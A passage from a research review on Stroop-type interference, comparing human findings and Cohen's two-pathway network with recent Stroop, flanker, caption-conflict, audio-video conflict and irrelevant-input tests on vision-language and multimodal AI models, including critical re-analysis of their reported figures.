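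Gregoire notes that researchers usually describe the Stroop effect as rising and then falling as children's reading improves, but children also get older while they learn, so reading skill is hard to separate from age. Training experiments avoid this problem. In the shape experiment, adults acquired a new skill within weeks, and the change in interference followed the training.

Reversing the interference between words and colours is harder. In Stroop's third experiment, 32 students practised naming the ink of conflicting words for eight days. Their time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds, while their time for 50 plain coloured symbols fell from 28.7 to 24.7. The extra time due to the words shrank from about 21 seconds to about 8. The students also became worse at ignoring ink when they read. Reading 50 words in conflicting ink took 19.4 seconds before the practice and 34.8 afterwards,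 but 22.0 the next day. In 1998 MacLeod gave people five or ten days of similar practice and found less interference from words, but no interference from ink in reading.

Eight days of training evidently could not undo years of reading, and the old habit returned almost at once. The shape experiment may also involve a different kind of competition. Blais and Besner mention Roelofs's argument that interference between colours and shapes differs fundamentally from that between colours and words. Even so, the reversal shows that an asymmetry in interference is not enough to divide processes into two types.

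### Can people stop themselves from reading?

If reading is automatic in the strict sense, a small change to how a word looks should not prevent it. In *The Stroop effect and the myth of automaticity*, Besner, Stolz and Boutilier (1997) coloured either a whole word or only one letter, leaving the rest grey, and people identified the colour by pressing a key. In the first experiment, people responded 103 milliseconds more slowly to conflicting words than to matching ones when the whole word was coloured, but only 72 milliseconds more slowly when one letter was.

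Besner and colleagues suspected that the matching words gave people a reason to read, since reading "green" in green ink gives the right answer. In the second experiment they replaced the matching words with meaningless strings such as "grend". People responded to conflicting words 34 milliseconds more slowly than to these strings when every letter was coloured, and 1 millisecond faster when only one letter was.

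The detailed times complicate the second result. Colouring one letter hardly changed the time for conflicting words (777 and 783 milliseconds), but it increased the time for meaningless strings from 743 to 784. One explanation is that finding the coloured letter added about 40 milliseconds in both cases, but conflicting words no longer interfered, which offset most of the delay.

Besner and colleagues concluded that people can avoid working out a word's meaning, and that they usually read because the situation encourages it. Neely and Kahan objected that people who concentrate on a single letter may never see the letters as a word, and that nobody claims people automatically understand a word they haven't properly perceived. On this view, reading could still be unavoidable once a person attends to the whole word. Lachter and colleagues' finding that flashed words had no effect outside the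 focus of attention fits this narrower claim. In 1983, Kahneman and Chajczyk found that adding a neutral word to the display weakened the interference from a colour word, which also suggests that attention affects reading.

Suggestion can reduce Stroop interference without any change to the display. In 2002, Raz and colleagues hypnotised people and told them that the words they would later see would look like meaningless symbols from a foreign language. After the session, while the suggestion was in force, highly suggestible people showed no Stroop interference, but less suggestible people still showed it. Raz and colleagues later reduced the interference with suggestion alone, so the effect did not depend on a hypnotic state.

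It is less clear that suggestion stops people from reading. In 2012, Augustinova and Ferrand found that it reduced the interference from colour names but not from words associated with colours, such as "sky". If people had stopped processing meaning, both should have fallen. They proposed that suggestion helps people deal with the competing response after they have read the word. The original result applies only to people selected for being highly suggestible. For most people, being told to ignore the word does not remove the interference. In 1965, Jensen tested about 400 people, and none could name the ink colour of conflicting words as fast as they named plain colours.

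### A model with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to show how one mechanism could produce both the reversal in the shape experiment and the ordinary Stroop effect. One pathway connects units for ink colours to units for spoken responses, and another connects units for words to the same response units, each through a layer of intermediate units. The network learns by adjusting the strength of its connections, and the word pathway becomes stronger because the network receives about ten times as much training on words as on colours. The amount of training is the only difference between the pathways, and neither is built to be automatic.

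Two further units represent the tasks of naming colours and reading words. They carry no information about the correct answer. An active task unit adds the same amount of input to every intermediate unit in its pathway, which makes that pathway more responsive.

The extra responsiveness comes from the logistic function, which converts a unit's total input x into an activation between 0 and 1:

activation = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

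The curve is steepest around x = 0 and nearly flat at −4, which is the resting input, or bias, of each intermediate unit. The task unit adds 4, which moves the units in its pathway to the steep part.

Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink. The ink sends an input of 2 to its intermediate unit, and the word, which has stronger connections, sends 3 to its own. When the task is to name the ink, the ink unit also receives 4 from its task unit, so its total is −4 + 4 + 2 = 2 and its activation is 0.88. The word unit gets no input from its task unit, so its total is −4 + 3 = −1 and its activation is 0.27. The word therefore has less influence than the ink, but it still has some.

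| Active task unit | Ink unit (input 2) | Word unit (input 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the ink | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Read the word | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Without a task unit, people would tend to read the word because its pathway is stronger. The task unit lets the weaker pathway win. When the task is to read, the ink colour produces an activation of only 0.12, which reproduces the asymmetry in Stroop's results. In the full network, the word pathway also has stronger connections from the intermediate units to the responses, which widens the difference. With the connection strengths the network learned, an unattended word produces an activation of about 0.20 and an unattended colour 0.14.

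The bias determines how well the network filters. To simulate displays in which the word and the colour are in different places, Cohen and colleagues lowered the bias from −4 to −4.9. The unattended word in the example would then produce an activation of 0.13 instead of 0.27. As with the softmax weights in a transformer, no finite setting brings this activation exactly to zero.

The same curve explains why a conflicting word usually slows responses more than a matching word speeds them up. Suppose the correct response unit has a total input of 2. A matching word that adds 1 raises the unit's activation from 0.88 to 0.95, while a conflicting word that subtracts 1 lowers it to 0.73. The decrease is about twice the increase because the unit is already close to its maximum. Earlier researchers had often proposed separate mechanisms for the two effects.

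The network also reproduced the main result of the shape experiment after Cohen and colleagues added an untrained pathway for shapes. Colours interfered with shapes early in training, and shapes interfered with colours at the end. This reversal did not require the connections in the colour pathway to weaken, because the pathways' relative strengths determined the interference.

The network did not fit some results. After five days of practice, colour naming and shape naming interfered with each other substantially in people but only a little in the network. It also failed to reproduce the reduced interference people show when the word appears well before the colour. Besner and colleagues pointed out that it had no obvious way to explain the effect of colouring one letter. Kanne and colleagues argued in 1998 that it could not explain what happens as the number of possible colours grows, and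 Cohen and colleagues answered this second criticism with a new simulation. The network also takes the task as given, so it describes how an instruction could affect processing once someone has understood it, but not how people turn the words "ignore the word" into the right setting.

### Adjusting after a conflict

In the network, the experimenters decide how strongly to activate the task unit. Botvinick and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the brain sets this level partly by monitoring conflict, which they defined as simultaneous activity in competing responses. In the simplest case, conflict is proportional to the product of the two activations. If the ink and word activations above passed directly to two responses, their product would be 0.88 × 0.27, or about 0.24. Without a word, the second unit would stay at its resting activation of about 0.02, and the product would be about 0.02.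 A high value signals that the person should concentrate harder on the task. If this raised the task unit's input from 4 to 5, the ink's activation would rise from 0.88 to 0.95 while the word's stayed at 0.27. Control would then amplify the relevant information without suppressing the rest.

The theory explains Gratton, Coles and Donchin's 1992 finding that flankers interfered less on trials just after a conflicting display than on trials after a compatible one. It also explains why Stroop interference shrinks when most trials in an experiment are conflicting, since frequent conflict would keep control high.

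Simpler kinds of learning can produce both patterns. Schmidt and Besner argued in 2008 that experiments with mostly conflicting trials often pair a particular word with a particular ink colour, so people learn to predict the response from the word. Mayr and colleagues found in 2003 that the drop in interference after a conflict disappeared when no display repeated from one trial to the next, which suggested that people were benefiting from repetition. Schmidt and Weissman removed both problems in 2014 and still found less interference after a conflict. So people do seem to adjust, but experiments without these precautions probably exaggerate how much.

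The adjustment requires some trace of the previous trial. A language model that receives each test question in a fresh conversation has none, because its weights do not change between questions. People who have just completed a hundred conflicting trials would therefore have an advantage over it.

### Lost time and few errors

Stroop interference mostly slows people down and has little effect on their accuracy. In Stroop's colour-naming experiment, 59% of the students left errors uncorrected, an average of 2.6 each in 200 responses to conflicting words. Across all students, the accuracy of final answers was about 99.8% for plain squares and 99.2% for conflicting words, although the conflicting words took 74% longer. These figures leave out the mistakes that people corrected, which added to their times instead. Besner and colleagues timed each key press and, when the whole word was coloured,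 recorded errors on 2.3% of trials with matching words and 4.4% with conflicting ones. Responses to the conflicting words were also 103 milliseconds slower.

Cohen and colleagues' network shows how interference can slow responses without causing many errors. Each response accumulates evidence at a rate that depends on its lead over the strongest competitor, and the network selects the first response to reach a threshold. If the ink and word units in the example fed two competing responses directly, the correct response's lead would fall from about 0.86 without a word to 0.61 with one. The correct response would take about 40% longer to reach the threshold but would usually still reach it first. People who answer before they have enough evidence are more likely to make errors. In a 1988 flanker experiment by Gratton and colleagues, some of the fastest responses to conflicting displays were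 wrong more often than chance.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so when it must answer immediately, it cannot take longer over a difficult case. Interference therefore affects its accuracy only when it changes the answer. A model whose accuracy falls by ten percentage points is not necessarily worse at filtering than a person who answers correctly but 100 milliseconds late. A model that loses no accuracy may still be affected, because the irrelevant channel may have reduced the margin between the right answer and the next best one.

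Experimenters can make the comparison fairer by giving people a strict deadline, so that some of the interference appears as errors instead of slower responses, or by measuring the model's margin as well as its answers. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the number of tokens it writes is a rough counterpart to response time.

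## Stroop, flanker and caption-conflict tests given to models

Researchers have given models many of the conflict tests that psychologists use on people, and have drawn opposite conclusions from the results. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) argues that transformers lack executive control, the ability to keep following a goal while suppressing a habitual response. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this control emerges without special design as models get larger. Both papers use versions of the Stroop task, but the differences between those versions matter a great deal.

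### One coloured word at a time

Wang and colleagues tested 47 vision-language models on pictures that included single Stroop words and flanker displays of letters or numbers. The open models had between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters.

Conflict lowered accuracy only slightly in these ordinary versions. On average, the models named the ink color correctly for 96.8% of matching words and 93.1% of conflicting ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Conflict reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 86.0% with flanking letters and from 85.9% to 82.4% with flanking numbers, and only the drop for numbers was statistically significant.

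*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports far more interference with similar pictures. Its 100 pictures showed ten colour words, each printed in ten inks, so the word and ink conflicted in 90 of them. Six models that write their own answers responded to the question "What color is the word in this image?" On the conflicting pictures, Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour, InstructBLIP gave it 28.9% of the time and LLaVA 54.4%. BLIP-2 named both the word and the ink in 31.1% of its answers.

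The question was deliberately ambiguous. Someone who sees the word BLUE in red ink could sensibly take it to ask which colour the word names, but Teker and colleagues counted "blue" as a mistake. The results therefore show which feature each model reports when the question allows either, not whether the model can ignore the word. All six models date from 2022 to 2024, and most have 7 billion parameters or fewer.

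### Small changes in wording

Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, one of the six models, also answered questions that clearly asked for the ink colour. It was right on 31.1% of the conflicting pictures when the prompt told it to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, and on 60.0% when a shorter prompt asked for the ink colour of the text without telling it to ignore anything. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the written word in the instruction may draw the model's attention to it.

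They then compared nine wordings, including the short prompt again, and the scores ranged from 24% to 97%. Some of the differences look trivial to a human reader:

| Main part of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image" | 88% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
| "State the ink color of the letters" | 37% |
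| "Ink color only" | 24% |

Their explanation does not fit these scores well. The lowest-scoring prompt never mentions the written word, while the one that tells the model not to name it scored nearly twice as high. The word "letters" appears in the highest-scoring prompt but also in one that scored 37%.

The nine scores probably cover all 100 pictures, including the ten with matching words, because they are whole percentages that 90 pictures could not produce. If the model got those ten right, it named the ink color correctly in about 16% of the conflicting pictures with the worst prompt and about 97% with the best. By the same calculation, the short prompt scored about 53%, compared with 60% the first time. Repeated tests can evidently differ by several points, but that is too little to explain the gap of about 80 points between the worst and best prompts.

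The model scored near 97%, so it can perceive ink colour and base its answer on it. Its failures with other prompts must therefore come from how it applies the instruction to the picture, not from poor colour vision. A study that uses only one prompt is also a poor guide to what a model can do.

### Why written words have so much influence

Teker and colleagues looked for the source of the interference in CLIP and SigLIP-2, which do not generate text. These models convert pictures and sentences into vectors, and are trained to give similar vectors to a picture and a matching description. Developers use such models as vision encoders in larger systems, and the version of LLaVA in this study has a CLIP encoder.

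The researchers compared each picture with ten sentences of the form "The text is written in red color" and counted the most similar sentence as the model's answer. When the word and ink color conflicted, CLIP picked the right ink 20.0% of the time and SigLIP-2 only 5.6%, while guessing would give 10%. With sentences such as "The text says red", they picked the right word 97.8% and 100% of the time, respectively. On a set of 23,338 pictures with varied backgrounds and tones, CLIP still scored far lower for ink (15.9%) than for words (99.5%).

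CLIP cannot follow instructions, so this result was not a failure to follow one. A sentence that contains "blue" may be a good match for a picture that contains the letters BLUE, whatever the rest of the sentence means.

To find out whether the meaning of the word mattered, Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with invented ones such as GRIV. CLIP then picked the ink colour for 78% of 500 pictures, so it can detect ink when no colour word competes. The invented words were both meaningless and missing from the list of answers, and either difference could explain the result. In another test, the researchers printed ZARP, also a meaningless word, in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time, so a word evidently needs only to match one of the available answers to interfere.

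The researchers also measured the distances between CLIP's vectors for plain patches of colour, grey words and coloured words. Adding words to the colours changed these distances more than adding colours to the words did, which suggests that a word affects the vector more than its colour does.

They then tried to change CLIP's choice by editing the vector. For each word and each ink, they averaged the vectors of the pictures that contained it and kept the dimensions that varied least, which gave a characteristic pattern, μ. To turn red into blue in a picture with vector E, they computed

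E′ = E − μ(red) + μ(blue)

An edit counted as successful if E′ was more similar to the sentence about blue than to the sentence about red. Edits to the word always succeeded, but edits to the ink succeeded in only 36.7% of cases and produced almost no average shift.

The word patterns were about twice as long as the ink patterns, so the word edits were larger. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the ink edits still did not work reliably when Teker and colleagues doubled their size. The patterns for different inks also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79, where 1 means the same direction, so swapping one ink pattern for another changes the vector less than swapping two distinct words does. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss colour information spread across many dimensions.

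CLIP responds strongly to words, much like the word pathway in Cohen and colleagues' network, but it has no task unit to strengthen the weaker pathway. In a larger system, the language model has to do that. Qwen2-VL's best scores suggest that a language model can, although Qwen2-VL has a different encoder and these edits were made only to CLIP.

### Labels on photographs

Written words interfered more in Wang and colleagues' realistic pictures than in their Stroop pictures. For some of the realistic pictures, an image generator created a photograph of an object, such as a car, and added the sentence "This is a truck" to it. The generator then made a second version, changing only the word "truck" to "car". Other pictures had a label describing a property, such as "plain" on a fancy cake. Others showed an animal in the wrong surroundings and were paired with a question about its natural habitat.

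| What the model had to identify | Possible conflict | Matching | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink colour | Colour word | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Object | Sentence blended into the object | 86.4% | 85.1% |
| Object | Sentence printed over the picture | 97.7% | 82.5% |
| Object | Sentence below the picture | 97.6% | 81.0% |
| Property | Word for a property | 97.1% | 56.2% |
| Known fact | Misleading scene | 95.1% | 69.4% |

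A false sentence below the picture hurt performance as much as one printed across it, so the models, unlike people, did not appear to benefit from the separation. Performance dropped most for properties, perhaps because whether a cake is plain or a figure looks evil is partly subjective, and a label can change a close decision.

Wang and colleagues compared pictures with true labels to pictures with false labels, not to unlabelled pictures. Their congruency effect therefore combines the help from a true label with the harm from a false one. For example, if a model recognised 90% of the objects without labels, and its accuracy fell from 98% with true labels to 81% with false ones, only nine of those 17 points would be harm from the false labels.

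They also asked models about both elements of each conflict. With objects and labels, 35 of the 47 models were better at reading the label, and average accuracy was 82.0% for labels and 72.1% for objects. With words and ink colors, 37 of the 43 models compared did about equally well on both, so a general preference for text cannot explain both results.

Wang and colleagues report that conflict lowered average accuracy on the simpler tasks from 85.2% to 56.7%, but these averages do not fit their results for each task. The lowest score for matching pictures is 85.9%, so no weighting could produce an average of 85.2%. An unweighted average of the ten rows in their breakdown gives a drop from 93.7% to 81.1%. Conflict clearly lowered accuracy, since it did so in every row, but the reported averages may exaggerate the effect. The size of the benchmark is also unclear. Wang and colleagues give a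 total of 4,410 tasks in seven categories, but their counts for the seven add up to 7,142, and the three realistic categories alone account for 4,410.

The benchmark also has harder "squared" versions, which add a second conflict that the model must resolve to choose the right option. Average accuracy on these fell from 63.4% with matching material to 29.7% with conflicting material, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

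### Longer lists of words

In a study first posted in March 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, Patel and colleagues made the Stroop task harder by adding more words. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received pictures of 1 to 40 items and had to read the words or name their colours. The items were matching colour words, conflicting colour words, a mixture of the two, neutral office-related words, or strings of the letter X.

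According to the EurekAlert! press release *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of 5 conflicting words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. Dolan gives lower figures for 40 words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude, and neither account explains the difference. Both describe a collapse in accuracy, and the press release reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

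The control conditions rule out some simple explanations. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes word reading as near-perfect. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that the models named the colours of the X strings without error. The models could therefore see the colours in a crowded picture, keep their place and write out a long list. They failed when the coloured items were words for other colours.

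On mixed lists, accuracy for the conflicting words fell to nearly zero, possibly because a model bases each answer partly on the answers it has already written. If it reads one word by mistake, its list looks more like a list of words than of ink colours, which could make it more likely to read the next word too. Matching words make this worse, because "blue" is the right answer to BLUE in blue ink whether the model is reading or naming colours. Besner and colleagues suspected something similar in people, who had a reason to read when some of the words matched their ink.

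An experiment with two words per picture supports this explanation. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, asked 13 open models to name the ink colour of both words and measured the probability they gave to the correct second colour. When the second word was in conflicting ink, 12 of the 13 gave its ink colour a higher probability if the first word had also been in conflicting ink. InternVL 3.5 4B got the second colour wrong 17.5% of the time after a matching word but 2.5% of the time after a conflicting one. The two words never shared a colour, so the models could not benefit from repetition, which had complicated the experiments on people.

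Hu calls this pattern conflict adaptation, the term for a similar adjustment in people, but accepts that a conflicting first word may just make the task clearer. Either way, a model's performance on one word depends on the words before it. A list of 40 words is therefore not the same as 40 separate Stroop tests, and its length could help or hurt the model's performance.

Patel and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, with no instructions. Although the model recognised the picture as a Stroop test and listed the words with their colours, it got only seven of the ten right.

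People stay accurate on long lists by slowing down, which Patel and colleagues' models could not do if they answered directly.

### When picture, sound and text disagree

In all these tests, the misleading word was in the same picture as the right answer. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the conflicting material in separate channels, sound and video. Its benchmark, MMA-Bench, has 658 short videos in which a visible object, such as a church bell, makes the sound. A second version of each video replaces the sound with one from a different category, such as a dog's bark. The models had to choose the category that best described either what was visible or what was audible.

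| Model | Visible, original sound | Visible, swapped sound | Audible, original sound | Audible, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.9% | 95.3% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 94.9% | 94.1% | 59.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 25.2% |

The Gemini models lost almost no accuracy on questions about the picture but did badly on questions about swapped sounds. A model that could not hear at all would produce much the same results. It could guess the original sound from the picture, since a church bell usually goes with ringing, and it would guess wrongly once the sound changed. The results therefore don't establish that the Gemini models could ignore sound but not pictures.

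Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Omni with one channel removed. With the sound removed, it answered 54.4% of the questions about sound correctly, more than the 46.6% it managed with the sound present. With black frames in place of the picture, it scored 33.7%, compared with 25.2% when the picture conflicted with the sound. A conflicting picture therefore lowered its score by about 9 points compared with no picture, rather than the 21 points one might infer from the table.

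On questions about the picture, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 71.5% without sound and 58.7% with a conflicting sound, a loss of about 13 points. By this measure, sound interfered with its answers about pictures at least as much as pictures interfered with its answers about sound. Black frames are unusual input and may themselves have reduced accuracy, so the 9-point loss on questions about sound could be an underestimate.

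Misleading text lowered accuracy more. When Chen and colleagues put a false caption before the question, such as "Vehicle" for a video without vehicles, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell to 37.8% on questions about the picture and 12.0% on questions about the sound. This is clearly cross-modal spillover, but not necessarily a failure to filter, since the model may have treated the caption as evidence about the video.

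Some errors in conflict tests may also come from preferences that have nothing to do with the conflict. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models choices with no right answer and told them to pick at random. Some pictures had labels that contradicted what they showed, as DOG would on a drawing of a cat. The models made each choice 50 times, and the researchers scored the results from 0 (the same option every time) to 1 (an even spread). With English instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.07 over all 100 picture tasks, GPT 5.1 scored 0.27 and Grok 4 Fast 0.68.

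These averages show that models can strongly favour one option when nothing supports it. If that option is the wrong answer in a conflict test, the test will exaggerate the interference. The averages do not show whether the models preferred labels to drawings, because they include many pictures without contradictory labels.

### Is control missing, or does it grow with size?

The main evidence for emergent control is how Wang and colleagues' results varied with model size. On the simpler tasks, conflict lowered the accuracy of small models but had little effect on large ones. On the squared tasks, small models scored at chance throughout, while large models scored above chance on matching material and below chance on conflicting material.

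Wang and colleagues compare the models to people who have to answer quickly. In a forced-response experiment, people must answer at a fixed signal, and the experimenters vary how long before the signal the display appears. With less than about 200 milliseconds, people can only guess. With slightly more, they take in enough to be misled, and their accuracy on conflicting displays falls below chance. After about 400 milliseconds, they largely overcome the conflict. In this analogy, the number of parameters corresponds to time, and the squared tasks are hard enough that even large models are still at the stage where they are misled.

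The analogy is suggestive but weak. An experimenter can give the same person more time, but a larger model is a different model, often with a better vision encoder and different training data, and any of these differences could improve its accuracy. People also recover on the squared tasks when they have long enough, while even the largest models never did. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy below chance as a sign that a model is processing the conflict. Such accuracy does show that the misleading material affected the answer, but a model that always followed that material, without processing any conflict, would also score below chance.

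Larger models were not reliably better at handling conflicts between separate channels either. Qwen3-Omni has about four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Omni, but it scored 14.6% on swapped sounds, while the smaller model scored 25.2%. After Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model on similar conflicts, it reached 79.8%, so the right training data can matter more than size.

Patel and colleagues argue that the models lack executive control, citing their collapse on longer lists and the design of transformers. Patel told Dolan that a transformer can only weaken the habit of reading, whereas executive control can inhibit it outright. This limit alone cannot explain the collapse, because Cohen and colleagues' network also only weakens the word pathway, yet it reproduces the main Stroop results found in people.

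Hu's results also suggest that models have some control. The 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models named every colour correctly in the two-word pictures. In InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of internal features that were more active after a conflict, then switched them off. Error rates on conflicting second words rose from 17.5% to 59.2% after a matching first word and from 2.5% to 20.8% after a conflicting one. Error rates on matching second words barely changed. The model seems to have learned features that help it handle conflict, but they are also active in many other situations and may not be specialised for control.

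Patel's position is more moderate than the study's abstract, which calls transformers "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. In the interview with Dolan, Patel accepted that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, but expected them to learn a skill specific to the task rather than general control. Patel also said that models tend to solve the task perfectly when they write and run code, but regards this as avoiding the test, much as a person might blur their vision to avoid reading the words. That objection is fair if the aim is to compare attention in transformers and people, but it doesn't matter to someone who only needs the right colours.

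The range of Qwen2-VL's scores fits neither view well. The same 7-billion-parameter model, given the same pictures, named the ink color almost perfectly with one prompt and mostly failed with another. The model could therefore select the ink color without being made larger, but some instructions did not reliably make it do so. Patel and colleagues' lists may show a similar problem, in which a model starts the right task and then drifts into a more familiar one.

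Researchers could test that possibility by showing a model a picture of 40 conflicting words and asking for the colour of only one, such as the word in the third row and second column, then repeating this for every position, in a fresh conversation each time. If accuracy stayed high, the collapse would be due to writing a long list of answers rather than to the number of competing words. If accuracy fell as far as it did with lists, Patel and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger. The newest models in their study date from 2025, so the experiment would also need to include later ones before anyone could call the collapse a limit of transformers in general.

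## Adding irrelevant but harmless input to a model's task

Unlike a false caption, harmless irrelevant input such as five seconds of silence gives a model no reason to change its answer. To study the effect of such input, researchers ask a model the same question with and without it and compare the answers. They can also vary the amount. *Back to the Question* (2026) took 9,052 questions that each need only one picture and repeated them with one, two, three and five extra pictures.

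### Why accuracy hides the effect

Accuracy counts right answers, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The influence rate counts both. For N questions:

influence rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / N

change in accuracy = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / N

In *When Silence Matters*, Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on the 1,319 school arithmetic problems of a benchmark called GSM8K. Their percentages imply these counts:

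| Added sound | Right answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Influence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,044 | – | – | – |
| Silence | 1,044 | 67 | 67 | 10.2% |
| Noise | 1,037 | 67 | 60 | 9.6% |
| Everyday sounds | 1,028 | 74 | 58 | 10.0% |

Silence turned about one right answer in 16 wrong and almost one wrong answer in four right, without changing the total.

If silence only disturbed answers that the model was unsure of, about as many answers should go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Accuracy falls only when more go from right to wrong. With everyday sounds, 74 answers went from right to wrong and 58 went the other way, a difference that could easily happen by chance. The influence rate therefore measures how unstable the answers are, not how much the sound lowers accuracy.

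### Silence, noise and everyday sounds

The full study covered six open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also used ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. They added five seconds of silence, five seconds of quiet random noise, or a recording from a collection of music, environmental sounds and sound effects.

Every model changed some of its answers, and accuracy usually fell slightly. The effects were largest on MMLU. Larger models changed fewer answers than smaller ones of the same design.

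Some of the harm was too large to dismiss as chance. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal scored 78.8% on the 1,172 science questions without sound and 74.4% with noise. The noise changed 123 answers from right to wrong and 71 from wrong to right.

Li and colleagues then varied the length of the silence and noise from 1 to 30 seconds. Longer sounds changed more answers and lowered accuracy further. This fits the softmax arithmetic, because each second of silence adds about 25 tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni, so 30 seconds add about 750. Louder noise also hurt performance more, although volume doesn't change the number of tokens. The tokens' content must therefore matter as well as their number.

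The influence rate also rose with temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable word. Li and colleagues conclude that random sampling amplifies the effect of irrelevant sound, but sampling changes answers even when the input stays the same. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, exactly one of two independent attempts will be correct with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. Without a comparison between two runs without sound, it is unclear how much of the increase the sound caused. The steeper fall in accuracy at high temperatures is better evidence for their conclusion.

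In people, a steady tone hardly affects memory for a list of letters, while changing sounds disrupt it much more. Psychologists normally use silence as the baseline for measuring these effects. But silence disrupted the models about as much as noise did, and everyday sounds were worse in some tests but not in others. One likely reason for the difference is that a person has nothing to hear in silence, while a model such as Qwen2.5-Omni has 125 extra tokens to process.

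The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Changing sounds seem to make it harder for people to rehearse items in order, whereas a model answering a typed question can use the whole question at every step. Everyday recordings also differ from noise in many ways besides how much they change. A closer test would give models either one repeated syllable or a series of different syllables, matched for length and loudness.

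### A focusing sentence and a majority vote

Li and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Phi-4-multimodal. The first was to put the sentence "Focus on the text or audio that contains useful information" before each question. On the science questions, this lowered the influence rate for both models and all three kinds of sound. The largest drop was for Phi-4-multimodal with noise, from 16.6% to 11.6%. But on the arithmetic problems, the rate rose in five of the six comparisons.

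More stable answers were not always more accurate. When silence was added to the science questions, Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy was 76.3% without the sentence and 76.2% with it. The sentence is also a weak test of instructions, because it leaves the model to work out which channel is useful instead of telling it to ignore the sound.

The second remedy was to generate eight answers at a temperature of 0.5 and take the most common one. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on the arithmetic problems, this cut the influence rate of silence from 10.2% to 4.3%. Some of the remaining 4.3% probably came from sampling, since two rounds of voting without sound would also sometimes disagree. Accuracy with silence rose from 79.2% to 85.3%, but accuracy without sound rose just as much, to 85.5%, so the gain came from voting in general rather than from better resistance to silence.

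For Phi-4-multimodal on the science questions, voting widened the gap between accuracy with and without noise from 4.4 percentage points to 6.3. The number of right answers that noise turned wrong fell only from 123 to 107, while the number of wrong answers it turned right fell from 71 to 33. Voting also requires the model to generate eight answers instead of one.

### Irrelevant text beside a picture

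The influence rate does not predict which answers will change. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang and colleagues came close to predicting this for yes-or-no questions about pictures. They added an encyclopedia sentence of 13 to 30 words after each question, excluding sentences that were too similar to the picture or contained words such as "yes" and "no". In one condition, the sentence directly followed the question. In another, a phrase introduced it as a caption "possibly related to the image". They tested four models on four benchmarks.

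As described earlier, a positive margin means "yes", and the added text turned LLaVA-1.5-7B's margin m, on questions about which objects a picture contains, into roughly 0.55m − 1.05. The formula has different consequences for strong and weak answers:

| Original margin | Margin with text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | Stays "yes" |
| 1 | −0.5 | Changes to "no" |
| −1 | −1.6 | Stays "no" |
| −3 | −2.7 | Stays "no" |

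The factor of 0.55 weakens the model's original preference in either direction, and the constant pushes every answer towards "no". If the formula were exact, answers could change only from "yes" to "no". The actual margins scatter around the formula, but most changes occurred where it predicts. The text changed 42.2% of the answers with the smallest original margins and 0.1% of those with the largest.

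To check whether the text merely added a fixed preference for "no", Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference when it received the text with a blank picture and subtracted this from the margin. The multiple was still about 0.55, so the text also weakened the influence of the original question and picture. The results did not depend on particular sentences, since two new random assignments of sentences to questions produced almost the same multiple and constant.

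The drift towards "no" was strongest in Qwen2-VL-7B on MME, a benchmark in which half the right answers are "yes". Without added text, the model correctly said "yes" to 90.6% of those questions. When the irrelevant sentence came with the phrase suggesting it might be a caption, that share fell to 21.1%, and overall accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.1%. The sentence without the phrase did not reduce overall accuracy, which was 87.8%.

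The phrase that introduces the caption is misleading, which makes this version of the experiment less harmless than it looks. A model that relies on the phrase might reasonably treat an object's absence from the caption as weak evidence that the object is absent from the picture.

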